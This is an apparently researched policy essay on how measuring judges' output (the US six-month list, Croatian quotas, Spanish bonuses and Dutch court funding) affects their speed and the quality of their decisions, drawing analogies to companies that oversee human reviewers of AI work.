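| Date of count | Motions over six months | Cases over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | 9,707 | 85,742 |
| 31 March 2025 | 9,645 | 89,136 |
| 30 September 2025 | 9,345 | 86,778 |
| 31 March 2026 | 9,593 | 85,476 |

The first two rows come from U.S. Courts' *March 2025 Civil Justice Reform Act* (2025), and the others from U.S. Courts' *CJRA Appendix A* (2025, 2026).

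A judge's total can depend more on the type of case than on the judge. In March 2026 one New Jersey judge had 35,696 of the old cases, about 42% of the national total. Most old cases belong to multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles a large group of related lawsuits, often over a drug or a medical product. Courts gave multidistrict litigation as a reason for 78,627 of the 89,136 old cases in March 2025. Overdue motions can also be concentrated with one judge. Judge Laura Taylor Swain, sitting as a visiting judge in Puerto Rico, had 1,728 of the 9,593 overdue motions in March 2026, while many judges had none.

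### The rush before each count

Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, worried that the list was leading judges to dismiss cases they would otherwise have kept, and suggested that somebody study it. De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman (2020), in *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability*, did so using the record of every federal civil case from 1980 to 2017. They also hand-coded a sample of 758 motions for summary judgment, in which one side asks the judge to decide the case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. These motions were filed in August and September 2011, on both sides of the cut-off in Thomas's example.

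They found that judges closed substantially more cases and decided more motions in the week before each count. Economists call this clustering before a deadline "bunching". One judge told the researchers that nobody likes being on this "report of shame". Law Street Media's *The Two Days of the Year When Most Summary Judgment Orders are Filed* found the same bunching in separate docket data, with peaks on 31 March and 30 September.

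Bunching doesn't prove that the list saves time, because a judge who would have ruled in early March might wait until the 31st. But de Figueiredo and colleagues also found that the list led judges to decide motions 10 to 30 days sooner on average, compared with 10 to 40 days in the 2018 draft that Thomas reviewed. According to the draft, the three-year limit on whole cases had no such effect, probably because judges already close most cases well before then.

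The list slowed decisions on the motions whose deadline was least pressing. A judge who spends March deciding motions from 29 August has less time for those from 31 August. Missing the deadline could also cause further delay. In the 2018 draft, about a fifth of the motions that judges had not decided before the March count waited until three weeks before the September count. Once a motion has appeared on the list, the judge gains little by deciding it in May rather than September.

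The study offers only suggestive evidence that judges also make more mistakes. In the 2018 draft, rulings made near the count were 18% more likely to favour defendants, and appeals courts were 40% more likely to send back cases closed in those weeks. A weakness of both comparisons is that judges choose what to finish in the last week of March. If they put off the hardest motions, that week's rulings would do worse on appeal even if the deadline did no harm.

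### Comparing motions on either side of the cut-off

Petkun avoids this problem by sorting motions by the date lawyers filed them rather than the date judges decided them. The method, called regression discontinuity, compares very similar cases that are treated differently because they fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. A motion filed on 29 August should be much like one filed on 31 August, except that the judge has about seven months to decide the first and thirteen to decide the second. The researcher fits a line to the average decision times on each side of the cut-off. If the lines don't meet there, the deadline probably caused the gap.

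Petkun applied this to nearly 500,000 summary judgment motions from 2005 to 2014, about half of which had a known decision date. Judges decided the motions with the least time before a count about 14% faster than those with the most. Petkun's *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), a version from the previous October, puts the gap at roughly 23 days, when the average motion took 5.4 months.

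The gap remains in most of the checks in that version's appendix. Petkun left out the motions nearest the cut-off, because a lawyer who knows about the list might time a filing to get an earlier ruling, and this made almost no difference. Petkun also tried four false cut-offs, one or two months away from the real ones. Three produced no clear gap, and the fourth produced a smaller one in the opposite direction, so seasonal patterns may affect the estimate slightly but are unlikely to explain all of it.

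Younger, female and non-white judges responded more strongly than their colleagues. Younger judges have more of their careers ahead of them, so their stronger response fits Petkun's suggestion that judges think about their prospects. Women and minority judges may also expect less forgiveness for a poor record, and the studies of lawyers' surveys provide some support for that expectation.

The 23-day gap does not measure the time the list saves. Suppose two motions would each take 160 days without the list. If the list leads the judge to decide the exposed one 11 days sooner and the other 11 days later, the gap is 22 days, even though litigants as a group have gained nothing.

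Petkun therefore estimated the total saving separately. The estimate used motions with about thirteen months until their first possible listing as a baseline for how judges would behave without a list, assuming that such a distant deadline hardly affects them. Compared with that baseline, the list cuts the time motions spend waiting by about 4%, or roughly a week per motion. Most of the saving comes from motions with the shortest deadlines, whose waiting time falls by about 14%, compared with about 1% for those with the longest.

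The 4% is much less certain than the 14% gap at the cut-off. The 95% confidence interval for the main estimate runs from a saving of 9% to a loss of 1%, so the list may save no time. The baseline may also be biased. If judges neglect motions with distant deadlines because of the list, as de Figueiredo and colleagues found, the baseline is too slow and the true saving is smaller. Petkun notes that some judges seem to hurry even these motions after seven months, perhaps because they misunderstand the rules. That would make the baseline too fast and the true saving larger.

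### What the speed costs

When a judge rules on a motion sooner, the lawsuit doesn't end sooner by the same amount. In Petkun's 2021 draft, judges decided the most exposed motions about 0.8 months sooner than the least exposed, but the lawsuits ended only about 0.4 months sooner. Petkun suspects that hurried judges cut corners, for example by postponing a difficult question that then takes longer to resolve. In some cases the explanation could be more innocent, because an early ruling doesn't move up a trial date already set. The published article also finds that later delays cancel part of the time saved.

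Appeals provide more direct evidence about quality. The 2026 article reports that appeals courts are more likely to reverse rulings on the more exposed matters. In the 2025 appendix, giving judges six more months raised the share of appealed rulings that the higher court upheld by about four percentage points in most versions of the test. When Petkun used only motions within one or two weeks of the cut-off, the effect was not statistically significant, though those samples are much smaller. According to the 2021 draft, the losing side appealed after about 27% of defendants' motions, so a four-point change affects about one ruling in every hundred motions.

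This is what we would expect from the multitask problem. An appendix to *Nudges for Judges* applies the problem to the list of overdue cases, treating speed as the duty outsiders can observe and procedural fairness as the one they can't.

Another possibility is that appeals judges read rulings from late March more sceptically. They know about the list. In 2018 a federal appeals court in Washington reviewed a three-line order that a trial judge had issued on 31 March, "barely before" the deadline, and suggested that the judge had drafted it hastily to avoid the stigma of being listed. A three-line order does look careless, but appeals judges may also give a sound order less benefit of the doubt than usual if it is issued on 31 March.

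It is much less clear whether the list changes who wins. The appendix shows no clear effect on whether judges grant or deny motions, although a shift of a couple of percentage points remains possible. Using a simpler statistical model, Petkun reproduced the earlier study's finding that the list favours defendants, but the effect disappeared under regression discontinuity. Law Street Media's figures also show little difference. Judges granted 52% of motions in September 2022, just before a count, and 53% in the preceding months.

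These results make it unlikely that the list helps defendants much overall, but the list might still affect individual cases. Gertner feared that judges would dismiss cases to get rid of them. Petkun points out that a judge in a hurry also has a reason to let a case continue, because denying summary judgment usually takes less writing and leaves the difficult questions for later. If some judges dismiss more cases and others let more continue, the averages would not show either effect.

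### Keep it, abolish it or publish something else

The best argument for the list is that delay hurts people. Petkun's draft cites research on applicants for US disability benefits, which found that an extra 2.1 months of processing reduced their long-run employment by 3.5% and annual earnings by 5.1%. Lawsuits are different, but a sacked employee may also have to put plans on hold until the judge rules. Shortening the wait by even a week would be worth a good deal to such people, and publishing a list is cheap.

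It is harder to say whether the time saved is worth the mistakes. By Petkun's estimates, the lawsuits behind 100 motions with the shortest deadlines end a total of about 1,300 days sooner than those behind 100 motions with the longest, and appeals courts uphold about one fewer ruling. Reopening a single case could take up a large part of that time. If haste affects unappealed rulings to the same extent, about three more of them would be bad, and no higher court would correct them.

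De Figueiredo and colleagues think that giving judges an incentive to work faster is probably a mistake, and would like Congress to abolish the list, which the courts can't do on their own. Thomas agrees, and reports that the 2018 draft proposed a stopgap in which the courts would also publish other information, such as how long each judge's cases or motions take on average.

With an average, every day of delay would count equally, so a judge would gain nothing by saving up decisions for 31 March and would still have a reason to finish a motion that was already late. But an average can mislead badly when one judge has an unusual caseload. U.S. Courts' *CJRA Table 4* (2026) gives the average number of overdue motions per judge in each circuit, a regional group of courts. The First Circuit, which includes Puerto Rico, has an average of 20.9, against 4.6 nationally. Without Swain's 1,728 motions,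 its average would be about 1.5.

The median would be less sensitive to such extremes, so it would do little to expose a motion that has waited for years. A judge with 100 motions could abandon the ten hardest without changing the median much, and could improve either figure by rushing the easy ones.

The courts would probably do better to keep naming late motions but stop tying the deadline to the date of the count. They could list every motion that took more than 214 days, including those the judge has since decided. Each motion would then have the same deadline, instead of anything from seven to thirteen months, and a judge could no longer keep late motions off the list by deciding them in late March. Petkun's draft also argues for making the incentive uniform. Judges would still hurry as a motion neared day 214, but these deadlines would fall throughout the year, so a judge would be less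 likely to face many in the same week.

A company that publishes its reviewers' overdue files could make the same change, or it could count the overdue files on days the reviewers can't predict. Either way, it still wouldn't know whether the reviewers had read the files carefully.

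## Croatia: annual case quotas checked every month

A Croatian judge who closes too few cases can face disciplinary proceedings and, after repeated failures, lose the job, whereas American federal judges who appear on the list of overdue cases risk little more than embarrassment. Croatia already had case quotas in 2007. In *Ocjenjivanje rada sudaca u Hrvatskoj, Sloveniji, Austriji, SR Njemačkoj i Švicarskoj*, Sesar and Šustić (2008) compared how five countries evaluate judges and criticised assessing them by the number of cases they finish.

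### How the quotas work

The justice minister sets the quotas after asking the Supreme Court's judges for their opinion. Ministarstvo pravosuđa's *Okvirna mjerila za rad sudaca* (2019) ("Framework Criteria for the Work of Judges"), the ministry's list for 2020, has a separate annual figure for each type of case. A judge in a municipal court, the lowest tier, who hears only ordinary civil suits owes 200 a year. The list assumes 220 working days, so with eight-hour days the figures imply roughly these times per case:

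| Type of case in a municipal court | Annual quota | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination or workplace bullying | 120 | 14.7 hours |
| Ordinary civil suit | 200 | 8.8 hours |
| Payment order | 500 | 3.5 hours |
| Enforcement against money owed to a debtor | 2,000 | 53 minutes |
| Routine land registry matter | 4,000 | 26 minutes |

In effect, each case counts as a fraction of a year's work. A judge could meet the quota with 120 ordinary suits (60% of the quota), 100 payment orders (20%) and 400 enforcements (20%). The main study of the system, Chen and Nagarathinam's *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*, puts a municipal civil judge's load at about 165 standard cases, which may reflect the earlier years it examined.

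The ministry gives judges 50% extra credit for finishing an old case inherited from a colleague, and lowers their quota if they have been ill. Judges get no credit for a prosecution that runs out of time. In an ordinary suit, they get about 50% more credit for a settlement than for a judgment. That makes sense if settlements prevent appeals, but it also gives judges a reason to press the two sides to agree.

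According to Chen and Nagarathinam, the president of each court checks every judge's progress toward the annual quota each month. A judge who falls behind gets a written warning. If the shortfall persists without good reason, the president must refer the judge to the State Judicial Council, and repeatedly falling below 80% of the quota can lead to removal. Centar Miko Tripalo (2024), a Croatian policy centre, found that court presidents and others who can start disciplinary proceedings are reluctant to do so, but that missed quotas are among the most common reasons when they do.

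The State Judicial Council also has measures of quality and timeliness, which should discourage judges from sacrificing quality for speed. When a judge applies to move to another court or become a court president, evaluators score the judge's previous five years out of 150 points. The Ministry of Justice and Public Administration's *Revision of the Methodology for Evaluating the Work of Judges*, a Norwegian-funded review, describes the system after a 2018 reform. Judges could earn up to 60 points for quantity and up to 60 for quality, which depends on how often a higher court overturns their decisions. Another 10 points covered matters such as writing decisions on time and taking cases in order. Before the reform, quantity was worth up to 80 points and quality only 45.

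These safeguards have gaps. A judge who never applies for another post never gets a score, although the court president's yearly decision is supposed to take quality into account. Judges who hear appeals automatically get full marks for quality, because nobody can bring an ordinary appeal against their decisions. The review also found that courts record reversals differently. In some courts, secretaries enter them when uploading the decision, and judges there end up with more points. Even with accurate records, reversals would be an imperfect measure of quality, because a higher court can overturn a decision for reasons unrelated to the quality of the judge's work.

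### The rush at the end of the month

Chen and Nagarathinam used the courts' electronic records to examine 4,071,618 civil and commercial decisions from 2010 to 2016. Case closures rose gradually over the first three weeks of the month and then surged, reaching about 60% above the daily average on the second-last day and roughly double the average on the last. The pattern held in every year, in municipal, commercial and county courts, and across case types.

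A few slow judges can't have produced such a regular pattern. It fits the monthly check well, because backlogs are so large that a judge always has some nearly finished cases to close before the president checks. But the study has no comparison group of judges without a monthly check, so ordinary office habits could account for part of the spike.

Bunching alone need not hurt anyone, since a judge may just sign a decision on the 30th instead of the 3rd of the next month. But Chen and Nagarathinam also found that judges issued late-month decisions sooner after the final hearing, and that litigants appealed them more often. The appeal rate rose by about 0.4 percentage points from a base of 4.3%, or about one extra appeal for every 250 decisions.

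In this comparison, "late" means the last ten days of the month, not just the last two. If judges hurry mainly in the last two days, including the other eight makes the measured effect smaller.

### Do more appeals mean worse decisions?

As with the American list, the cases that judges choose to close at the deadline may differ from the rest. Closing easy cases is the obvious way to raise a count quickly, but Chen and Nagarathinam point out that this would work against their finding, because people appeal easy cases less.

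Suppose litigants appeal 2% of easy cases and 6% of hard ones when judges take their time. If the two kinds are equally common, the appeal rate is 4%. If three-quarters of late-month cases are easy, the rate should fall to 3%. A researcher who finds 4.4% and ignores the change in mix will report an increase of 0.4 points, although haste added 1.4.

However, the quota could also push judges towards harder cases. A judge who is 1% of a year's work behind can catch up by deciding two ordinary suits or 20 enforcements. If the two suits need only a final revision, they are quicker to finish, and they may well be more contentious. Chen and Nagarathinam reply that if judges were saving hard cases for the deadline, the gap between the final hearing and the decision would be longer at month-end, but it is shorter. This is good evidence that judges are not saving up difficult old drafts, but weaker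 evidence that they are not saving contested cases that had their final hearing earlier the same month.

They also stress that the estimate hardly changes when they control for the month, weekday, week and year, but those controls do little to make the lawsuits more comparable. It is more reassuring that the pattern persists when they compare each judge's late decisions with the same judge's earlier ones, and when they look only at cases where both sides had lawyers.

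Petkun's comparison of motions on either side of a cut-off would be harder to repeat in Croatia, where the deadline recurs every month and soon applies to every group of cases.

Even if haste causes the extra appeals, some of the appealed decisions may be correct. The losing side may appeal because the judge explained a correct decision badly, or because its lawyer has learned to distrust decisions made at the end of the month. Appeals can also understate the harm, since someone with a small claim may not appeal a bad decision. Chen and Nagarathinam do not report how many of the appeals succeeded, which would be a better, though still imperfect, measure of error. They are collecting data on the length of judgments and the law cited in them, to see whether late-month reasoning is less thorough.

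The reversal score is unlikely to deter an individual judge from rushing. A judge who decides 200 suits a year, half of them in the last ten days of each month, would face about two extra appeals in five years at the average rate. Even if both succeeded, two reversals in 1,000 decisions would have little effect on the score.

### The losses of defendant firms

Chen and Nagarathinam claim that late-month decisions cost defendant firms about a third of their later profit. They matched about a million cases to company accounts and followed 248,326 firms. They found no comparable gap in profit trends before the decisions, so the late-month firms were probably not already in decline.

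The fall is relative to firms with decisions earlier in the month. In the main estimate, those firms' profits rose by 0.397 log points, or about 49%, after the case closed. The rise was 0.392 log points smaller for late-month firms, so their profits stayed almost the same on average rather than falling by a third.

A somewhat hurried decision seems unlikely to do this much damage. One extra appeal per 250 cases can't explain it. Mistakes could, but only if haste made them heavily favour plaintiffs, because a defendant firm benefits when a claim against it is wrongly dismissed. The study does not show that haste had this effect.

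The way the study measures profit may also exaggerate the effect. It uses the logarithm of profit plus one, which is very sensitive to firms whose profit falls to zero. If about four firms in every hundred went from a profit of 10,000 to nothing and the others did not change, the average of this measure would fall by 0.39, the same as if every firm had lost about a third of its profit.

Some of the sample sizes are puzzling too. The method takes one average from before the decision and one from after it, so 248,326 firms should give nearly 497,000 observations, but the main estimate has 264,417. Loss-making firms may have dropped out, because a negative number has no logarithm, and they could be the ones that suffered most. The bunching result is much more reliable, because it depends only on a count of decisions by date.

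### The fight over the targets

Chen and Nagarathinam report that in 2020 the ministry raised quotas in several divisions, by as much as half in some. The ministry argued that backlogs had fallen and the quotas needed recalibrating. One proposal would have raised the quota for investigating judges from about 600 matters to 900, but the quota was still 600 in the list that took effect that January.

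Judges' associations called the new quotas unrealistic. The judges' association warned that quotas too large for a working year of 220 days would push judges towards rubber-stamping. About half the judges at the High Commercial Court, traditionally one of the better-performing courts, could not meet the 2020 target, so it was probably too high, at least for that court.

But the ministry had reason to want more output. *Okvirna mjerila za rad sudaca*, a presentation by Mates (2024) for Centar Miko Tripalo, cites the European Union's 2023 figures, in which Croatia had the most judges per inhabitant and the most pending civil and commercial lawsuits. Croatia received about 50% more new lawsuits per inhabitant than the EU average, but had twice as many judges.

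Figures from the Municipal Civil Court in Zagreb, a large court, show that judges and court advisers resolved an average of 204 cases each in 2020 and 348 in 2022. Harder work is unlikely to explain the whole 70% increase. The first year of the pandemic is a poor baseline, and the mix of cases may also have changed, so the figures provide little evidence about the effect of the quotas.

Since then the government has adjusted the system but kept its core. The Norwegian-funded review compared Croatia with Austria, Portugal and the Netherlands, and expressed doubt that anyone could set realistic and fair quotas across different areas of law. It still recommended keeping the points system, partly because Croatian judges expect "the objectivity of fixed numbers and quotas".

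The disciplinary threshold has probably become stricter. A bill before the Croatian parliament (Hrvatski sabor, 2022) proposed raising it from 80% of the quota to 100%. This fits the later review, which describes referral as compulsory whenever a judge misses the quota without good reason.

The judges' association and the Supreme Court challenged the minister's power to set the quotas, arguing that the executive should not decide how much work judges must do. The Constitutional Court rejected the challenge in February 2023, relying on its own earlier ruling (Ustavni sud Republike Hrvatske, *Odluka Ustavnog suda Republike Hrvatske*, 2023). By April 2024 the Supreme Court had refused even to discuss the minister's latest proposal, according to Mates. A survey by Centar Miko Tripalo found that judges were very unhappy with the quotas. Some wanted to abolish them, and others wanted judges to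 set them. In *Okvirna mjerila za rad sudaca*, a commentary on the survey, law professor Uzelac (2024) argues that the quotas create only an appearance of promotion on merit.

The government changed the promotion score again in 2025. Its final bill, *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o sudovima* (Vlada Republike Hrvatske, 2025), raised quantity and quality to 70 points each, citing advice from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Croatia wants to join. It also cut the timeliness category from 10 points to 4. That seems a mistake, because this category covers whether judges take cases in order, and judges who do can't save quick cases for the deadline.

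### Ways to weaken the deadline

Chen and Nagarathinam suggest using rolling or quarterly evaluation windows, weighting cases by complexity, penalizing reversals, and reviewing decisions from the deadline period a second time. They tested none of these measures. But their data show that judges bunched even though Croatia already weighted cases by type and scored reversals, so crude versions of those two measures are not enough to prevent this.

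Finer weights would still help make the quotas fairer. Mates proposes that judges record the hours they spend on each case, so that the ministry could calculate average times and split categories in which the times vary widely. The ministry would trust judges to report their hours accurately, with the safeguard that a judge who exaggerates will look inefficient beside colleagues. This safeguard works only if most judges are honest, because if they all exaggerate, the averages rise and nobody stands out.

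Under a rolling window, the court president would look at the previous twelve months instead of the current calendar month. A judge who must close 200 suits a year needs to close about 17 a month. A judge who has closed 13 by the 28th is four cases short, which is over a fifth of the month's total but only 2% of a rolling year's, so there is much less reason to finish them by the 30th. A judge close to the disciplinary threshold would still rush before a check, and a rolling window wouldn't stop judges from preferring quick cases. Quarterly windows are less promising because they could replace twelve small rushes with four larger ones, as the half-yearly rush in American courts suggests.

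Mates also proposes starting disciplinary proceedings only after a judge has deviated substantially from the average for several years. Judges would then have much less reason to fear a bad month, but a truly idle judge would go undisciplined for longer.

A second review could catch mistakes that nobody appeals. It would also provide the evidence that the study lacks, if the reviewers read samples from the middle and the end of the month without knowing the dates. But judges who knew which days were under review could rush a few days earlier. Deciding what powers the reviewers should have is a harder problem in a court. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Croatian procedure that let a meeting of a court's judges force the panel hearing a case to change its decision. Croatia's government responded by having research departments in the higher courts read draft decisions and notify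 the panel in writing when a draft departs from settled practice. Panels below the Supreme Court can still keep their drafts. A company can reopen the decisions of a person reviewing an AI's work far more easily, so it could correct the mistakes it finds as well as count them.

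## Spain and the Netherlands: paying judges and courts by output

Croatia's quotas mainly threaten judges who close too few cases. Spain has also paid a bonus to judges who close many, although Council of Europe standards advise against this. The Netherlands has paid courts, rather than individual judges, for their output. *Formula over Function* (Contini, Mohr and Velicogna, 2014) compares Spain and the Netherlands, which measure work in much the same way.

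### How Spain turned cases into hours

The General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spain's judges, began measuring workloads in the late 1980s to work out how many judges and staff each court needed. In 2000 it approved a more careful set of *módulos*, or standard times for each type of case, to measure the work of individual judges. The times cover preparing the case, meeting the parties and the hearing.

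In a civil court of first instance, one point stood for one hour. A large claim earned 12 points, a smaller claim 3.25, an eviction 1.25 and a mortgage proceeding 1. The council could award up to 130 points for an exceptionally demanding case. It assumed a working year of 1,650 hours and took off 20% for activities that the scale left out, so a judge's standard was 1,320 points. As in Croatia, each case counted as a fraction of the standard, so a judge's output was

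$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_i n_i h_i}{H}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of cases of type $i$ the judge decided, $h_i$ is the standard time for that type and $H$ is the number of hours available for casework.

Averages like these are reasonable for deciding how many judges a court needs, because easy and hard cases largely cancel out over thousands of files. They are less fair for assessing one judge over six months, because that judge may have drawn several hard cases.

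A 2003 law nevertheless tied pay to the measure. Judges who beat their standard by 20% in a half-year would earn a bonus of 5% to 10% of their fixed pay. Those who fell below 80% of it through their own fault would lose 5%, after a hearing. In practice the bonus was 5%, and Contini and colleagues report that the council never cut anyone's pay.

### Annulled, replaced and replaced again

In Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia de 3 de marzo de 2006* (2006), the Supreme Court annulled the council's rules for running the scheme. The council summarised the court's reasons in the regulation that eventually replaced those rules, Consejo General del Poder Judicial's *Acuerdo de 29 de noviembre de 2018* (2018). The court objected that the standard times came from groups of judges in selected courts and took no account of what each case required. It also found that the council had not explained why a given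 type of case earned one score and not another. The court annulled only the council's regulation, so the law's promise of a bonus survived. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, wrongly says that the court ruled against the law itself.

After talks with the judges' associations, the council brought the bonus back in 2008 with an extra tier and no pay cut. In February 2012 the Supreme Court ruled against this version too, in a case brought by one of the associations. Its objection was broader this time. According to Contini and colleagues, the court said the *módulos* covered only the parts of a judge's work that were easiest to observe and measure, and ignored the quality of decisions and whether they complied with the law.

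Even so, the council was still using the system it adopted in December 2007 when it approved new rules in 2018. By then the judges' association APM wanted to replace the bonus with a career supplement (APM, *Conclusiones 2ª ponencia*, 2017). Two other associations challenged the new rules in the Supreme Court, according to notices in Spain's official gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2019), but the council put the rules into effect that October.

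| Output against the standard | 2004 scheme | 2008 scheme | 2019 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 120% | 5% bonus | 5% bonus | Bonus of at least 5% |
| 100% to 120% | Nothing | 3% bonus | Nothing |
| 80% to 100% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Below 80% | 5% cut, never applied | Nothing | Nothing |

The council dropped the pay cut in 2018 because it believed a later law had implicitly repealed it. To answer the court's complaints about the standard times, the council surveyed a random sample of courts, discarded answers far from the average and published its method. It did not set a separate target for each court because it thought this impractical, but judges can apply for extra credit for unusually demanding cases, in proportion to the time those cases took.

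The council rounds each average up to the next quarter of an hour, which may cause trouble. An order that takes 16 minutes on average is credited as 30 minutes, nearly double, while a judgment that averages ten hours and one minute gains only 14 minutes. A judge who needs a few more hours of credit therefore has a reason to look for short tasks.

The most recent dispute was over the size of the bonus. A judge who had beaten the target in the last quarter of 2019 received less than 5%, and the government argued that the amount depended on its budget. In *Sentencia núm. 1027/2024* (2024), the Tribunal Supremo ruled that judges who pass 120% of the target have a right to at least 5%, whatever the budget. Otherwise, it reasoned, the government and parliament could in effect abolish the bonus by underfunding it. The ruling protects judges from a government that might want to cut their pay, but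 it doesn't make the target a better measure of their work.

### What the bonus did to output

*Performance Pay and Judicial Production*, by Bagues and Esteve-Volart, found that the 2004 scheme raised average output and put more judges over the 120% threshold, but the most productive judges reduced theirs. Contini and colleagues give figures from a 2010 version of the study. Between the first half of 2003 and the second half of 2005, output rose by 7% and costs by 2%. The number of judges just above 120% grew, while the number above 160% fell by about a quarter.

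This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else that changed in those two years could explain part of the 7%. The clustering is much harder to attribute to other causes, because it moved when the council changed the rules. In 2008, when judges could earn 3% for meeting the standard, fewer of them finished just above 120% and more finished just above 100%. Total output was slightly lower than in 2005 and costs were 0.7% higher, so the extra tier apparently didn't increase output.

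More judges also fell below 80% after the council removed the pay cut. The council had never imposed the cut, so the threat alone may have kept some judges above 80%.

Bagues and Esteve-Volart say that the fall in output among the most productive judges fits a loss of intrinsic motivation, meaning that judges who had worked hard out of pride or a sense of duty did so less once their pay depended on output. Contini and colleagues agree, and argue that economic self-interest can't explain the fall because nobody gets paid for producing less.

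But self-interest could explain some of it. If a judge would otherwise reach 165% in one half-year and 95% in the next, he or she would earn one bonus. By holding back some nearly finished judgments until the second half-year, the same judge can reach 130% in both and earn two. Total output is unchanged, but the judge is no longer in the group above 160%. Some judges may also have worried that very high output would lead the council to raise the standard. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to follow individual judges over several half-years and see whether those who dropped from the top group produced less in total or spread the same output more evenly.

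If the loss of motivation is real, it is a serious problem, because it affected the judges who needed the bonus least. An employer who pays raters extra for exceeding a daily target could discourage its most dedicated raters in the same way, and would not notice if it looked only at the average.

None of these figures measure quality, so the 7% may come from longer hours, as the council wanted, or from shorter judgments and quicker cases.

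### When the points depend on the decision

Choosing quick cases affects which litigants wait, and a points scale can also affect who wins if different decisions in the same case earn different numbers of points. Gabriel Doménech Pascual, a law professor, developed a theoretical model of this effect in *La perniciosa influencia de las retribuciones variables de los jueces* (2008), after hearing rumours in the courts that the bonus was changing judges' decisions.

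Judges care about getting the law right, but also about pay and free time. The discomfort of deciding a clear case wrongly outweighs a point or two. But when a judge could defend either decision, even a small difference in points or working time can influence the choice, and an honest judge may not notice.

Doménech is most worried by the example of investigating judges, who gather evidence in a criminal case and then decide whether it should go to trial. The Spanish scale gave these judges more points for sending the accused to trial than for ending the case. Even someone who is later acquitted has had to go through a trial.

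In an example with invented numbers, an investigating judge needs 792 points in a half-year to reach 120% of a standard of 660. The judge has 770 points and 15 borderline cases left, and earns two points for sending a case to trial and one for ending it. Ending all 15 would bring the total to 785, seven points short. Sending seven to trial and ending the other eight brings it to exactly 792. Seven people then face trial who otherwise would not have, and nobody reading their files would see anything wrong, because each decision is defensible on its own.

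Doménech's other examples are about procedure. A judge who decides two related lawsuits together may lose the points for one of them, even if a single trial would be cheaper and avoid contradictory judgments. Enforcing criminal sentences earned no points, so a judge working towards the bonus had a reason to postpone it.

Doménech claims only that the data suggest the rumours are not unfounded, and they support no more than that. If investigating judges send more cases to trial after a bonus is introduced, the cause may be the points or a change in the kinds of cases they get. A convincing test would compare the same kind of borderline case before and after the council changed the points for one outcome, or compare judges just below the threshold with judges who had already passed it. The model doesn't need much data to serve as an argument against a particular scale, though, because paying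 more for one outcome than for the other is plainly a bad idea, even if most judges ignore the difference.

### The case for counting

According to the preamble to Spain's 2003 law, a fair pay system can't ignore judges who work especially efficiently (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2003). The preamble also gives a reason why the scheme leaves judges independent, which is that their own council certifies who met the target and the justice ministry only receives the result. This is a real protection, although the council needs a favourable report from the ministry before it sets the targets.

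Another argument for counting is that nobody has to assess the judge's decisions, so judges have no reason to guess what an evaluator likes. A judge gets the same 12 points for a large claim whether the ruling is for or against the government. A crude count may well threaten decisional independence less than a panel of superiors grading legal reasoning would.

That argument holds only if every outcome earns the same number of points, which was not true for Spain's investigating judges. Even equal points don't entirely solve the problem, because one outcome often takes longer to write up. If a judge earns eight points for a decision either way, but granting the claim takes ten hours and refusing it takes six, refusing earns more points per hour. The council could set each outcome's points by the time it takes, but then the points differ again, and a judge who is unusually quick at one kind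 of decision will earn more points per hour by making it. A count is therefore fairly neutral between political sides, but much less so between short and long answers.

The Supreme Court's 2012 ruling exposes a different weakness in measures that ignore quality. They prevent evaluators from imposing their own opinions, but they also give judges no credit for being careful. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests making less pay depend on the count. Spain's 5% is modest by the standards of most bonus schemes, but it was enough to make judges' output cluster just above the thresholds.

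### How the Netherlands pays its courts

The Dutch system also begins with standard times. In 2002 the Netherlands created a Council for the Judiciary (Raad voor de rechtspraak) to supervise the courts and distribute their funding, which the justice minister had done before. The council adopted a workload model called Lamicie, which divides cases into 53 categories and estimates how many minutes judges and staff spend on each. In the 2005 version, a contested job dismissal took 303 minutes of a judge's time and a rent case took 110. Outside researchers were to repeat the measurements every three years.

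The ministry pays the council a price for each case the courts finish. For 2011 to 2013, these prices ranged from €140 for a case in the lowest courts to €3,615 for a civil appeal, and the payments made up about 95% of the ministry's contribution. The council then agrees a production target and a budget with each court. A court that beats its target by up to 5% gets 70% of the value of the extra work added to its next budget. For example, a court with a target worth €20 million that produced 3% more would do €600,000 of extra work and receive €420,000 for it.

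None of this money goes to individual judges. The court's board can spend it on technology, clerks or part-time judges. Contini and colleagues think this is an important advantage over the Spanish scheme, in which a formula automatically determines who gets a bonus, with no opportunity to discuss what the numbers mean. In the Netherlands the ministry, the council and the courts negotiate at each stage, and a poor result can lead to a discussion of how the court organises its work.

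The Dutch judiciary expected output funding to threaten quality, so it also set up a quality system called RechtspraaQ. Courts survey their staff, lawyers, litigants and other users every four years. A committee of outsiders, such as professors, lawyers and prosecutors, visits at the same interval. Judges also review one another's work, and each court checks its progress every two years. Together, these checks assess a court far more broadly than Spain's points system assesses a judge.

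However, quality affected a court's funding much less than output did. Under the funding rules, the results of the quality system should influence the price per minute, but Contini and colleagues could not establish how. A court could calculate what it would gain by finishing more cases, but not what it would gain by treating litigants better.

According to a 2011 United Nations report, which Contini and colleagues quote, Dutch judges had helped develop the workload measures and had criticised them relatively little. The judges became more critical soon afterwards.

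### The Leeuwarden manifesto

In mid-December 2012, seven judges of the appeal court in Leeuwarden, in the northern Netherlands, published a protest called *Manifest* (2012). The immediate cause was the appointment of new court boards, a process they thought the council controlled too much. But they also wrote that the judiciary was coming to resemble a large company in which production figures came first. They said that managers routinely assessed judges on statistics and rated their work largely by quantity, so many cases did not get the attention they deserved. They wanted judges to have real influence over appointments, former judges to make up a majority of the council, and quality to take priority over quantity.

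About 700 of the roughly 2,500 Dutch judges, or 28%, supported the manifesto, though a member of parliament put the share at one in three in Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* (2013). The drafters counted the 700 themselves, having asked supporters to reply by email, but the council used the figure too. The president of the Supreme Court also warned that accidents would happen if nobody acted.

The council then visited nearly every court and reported what it heard in *Voorlopige opbrengst dialoog Raad en gerechten* (Raad voor de rechtspraak, 2013). Production pressure was by far the most discussed subject, especially in criminal, family and youth cases. Judges described unacceptably long hours and too little time for training or talking to colleagues. Some managers discouraged them from adjourning cases, which the judges regarded as improper pressure.

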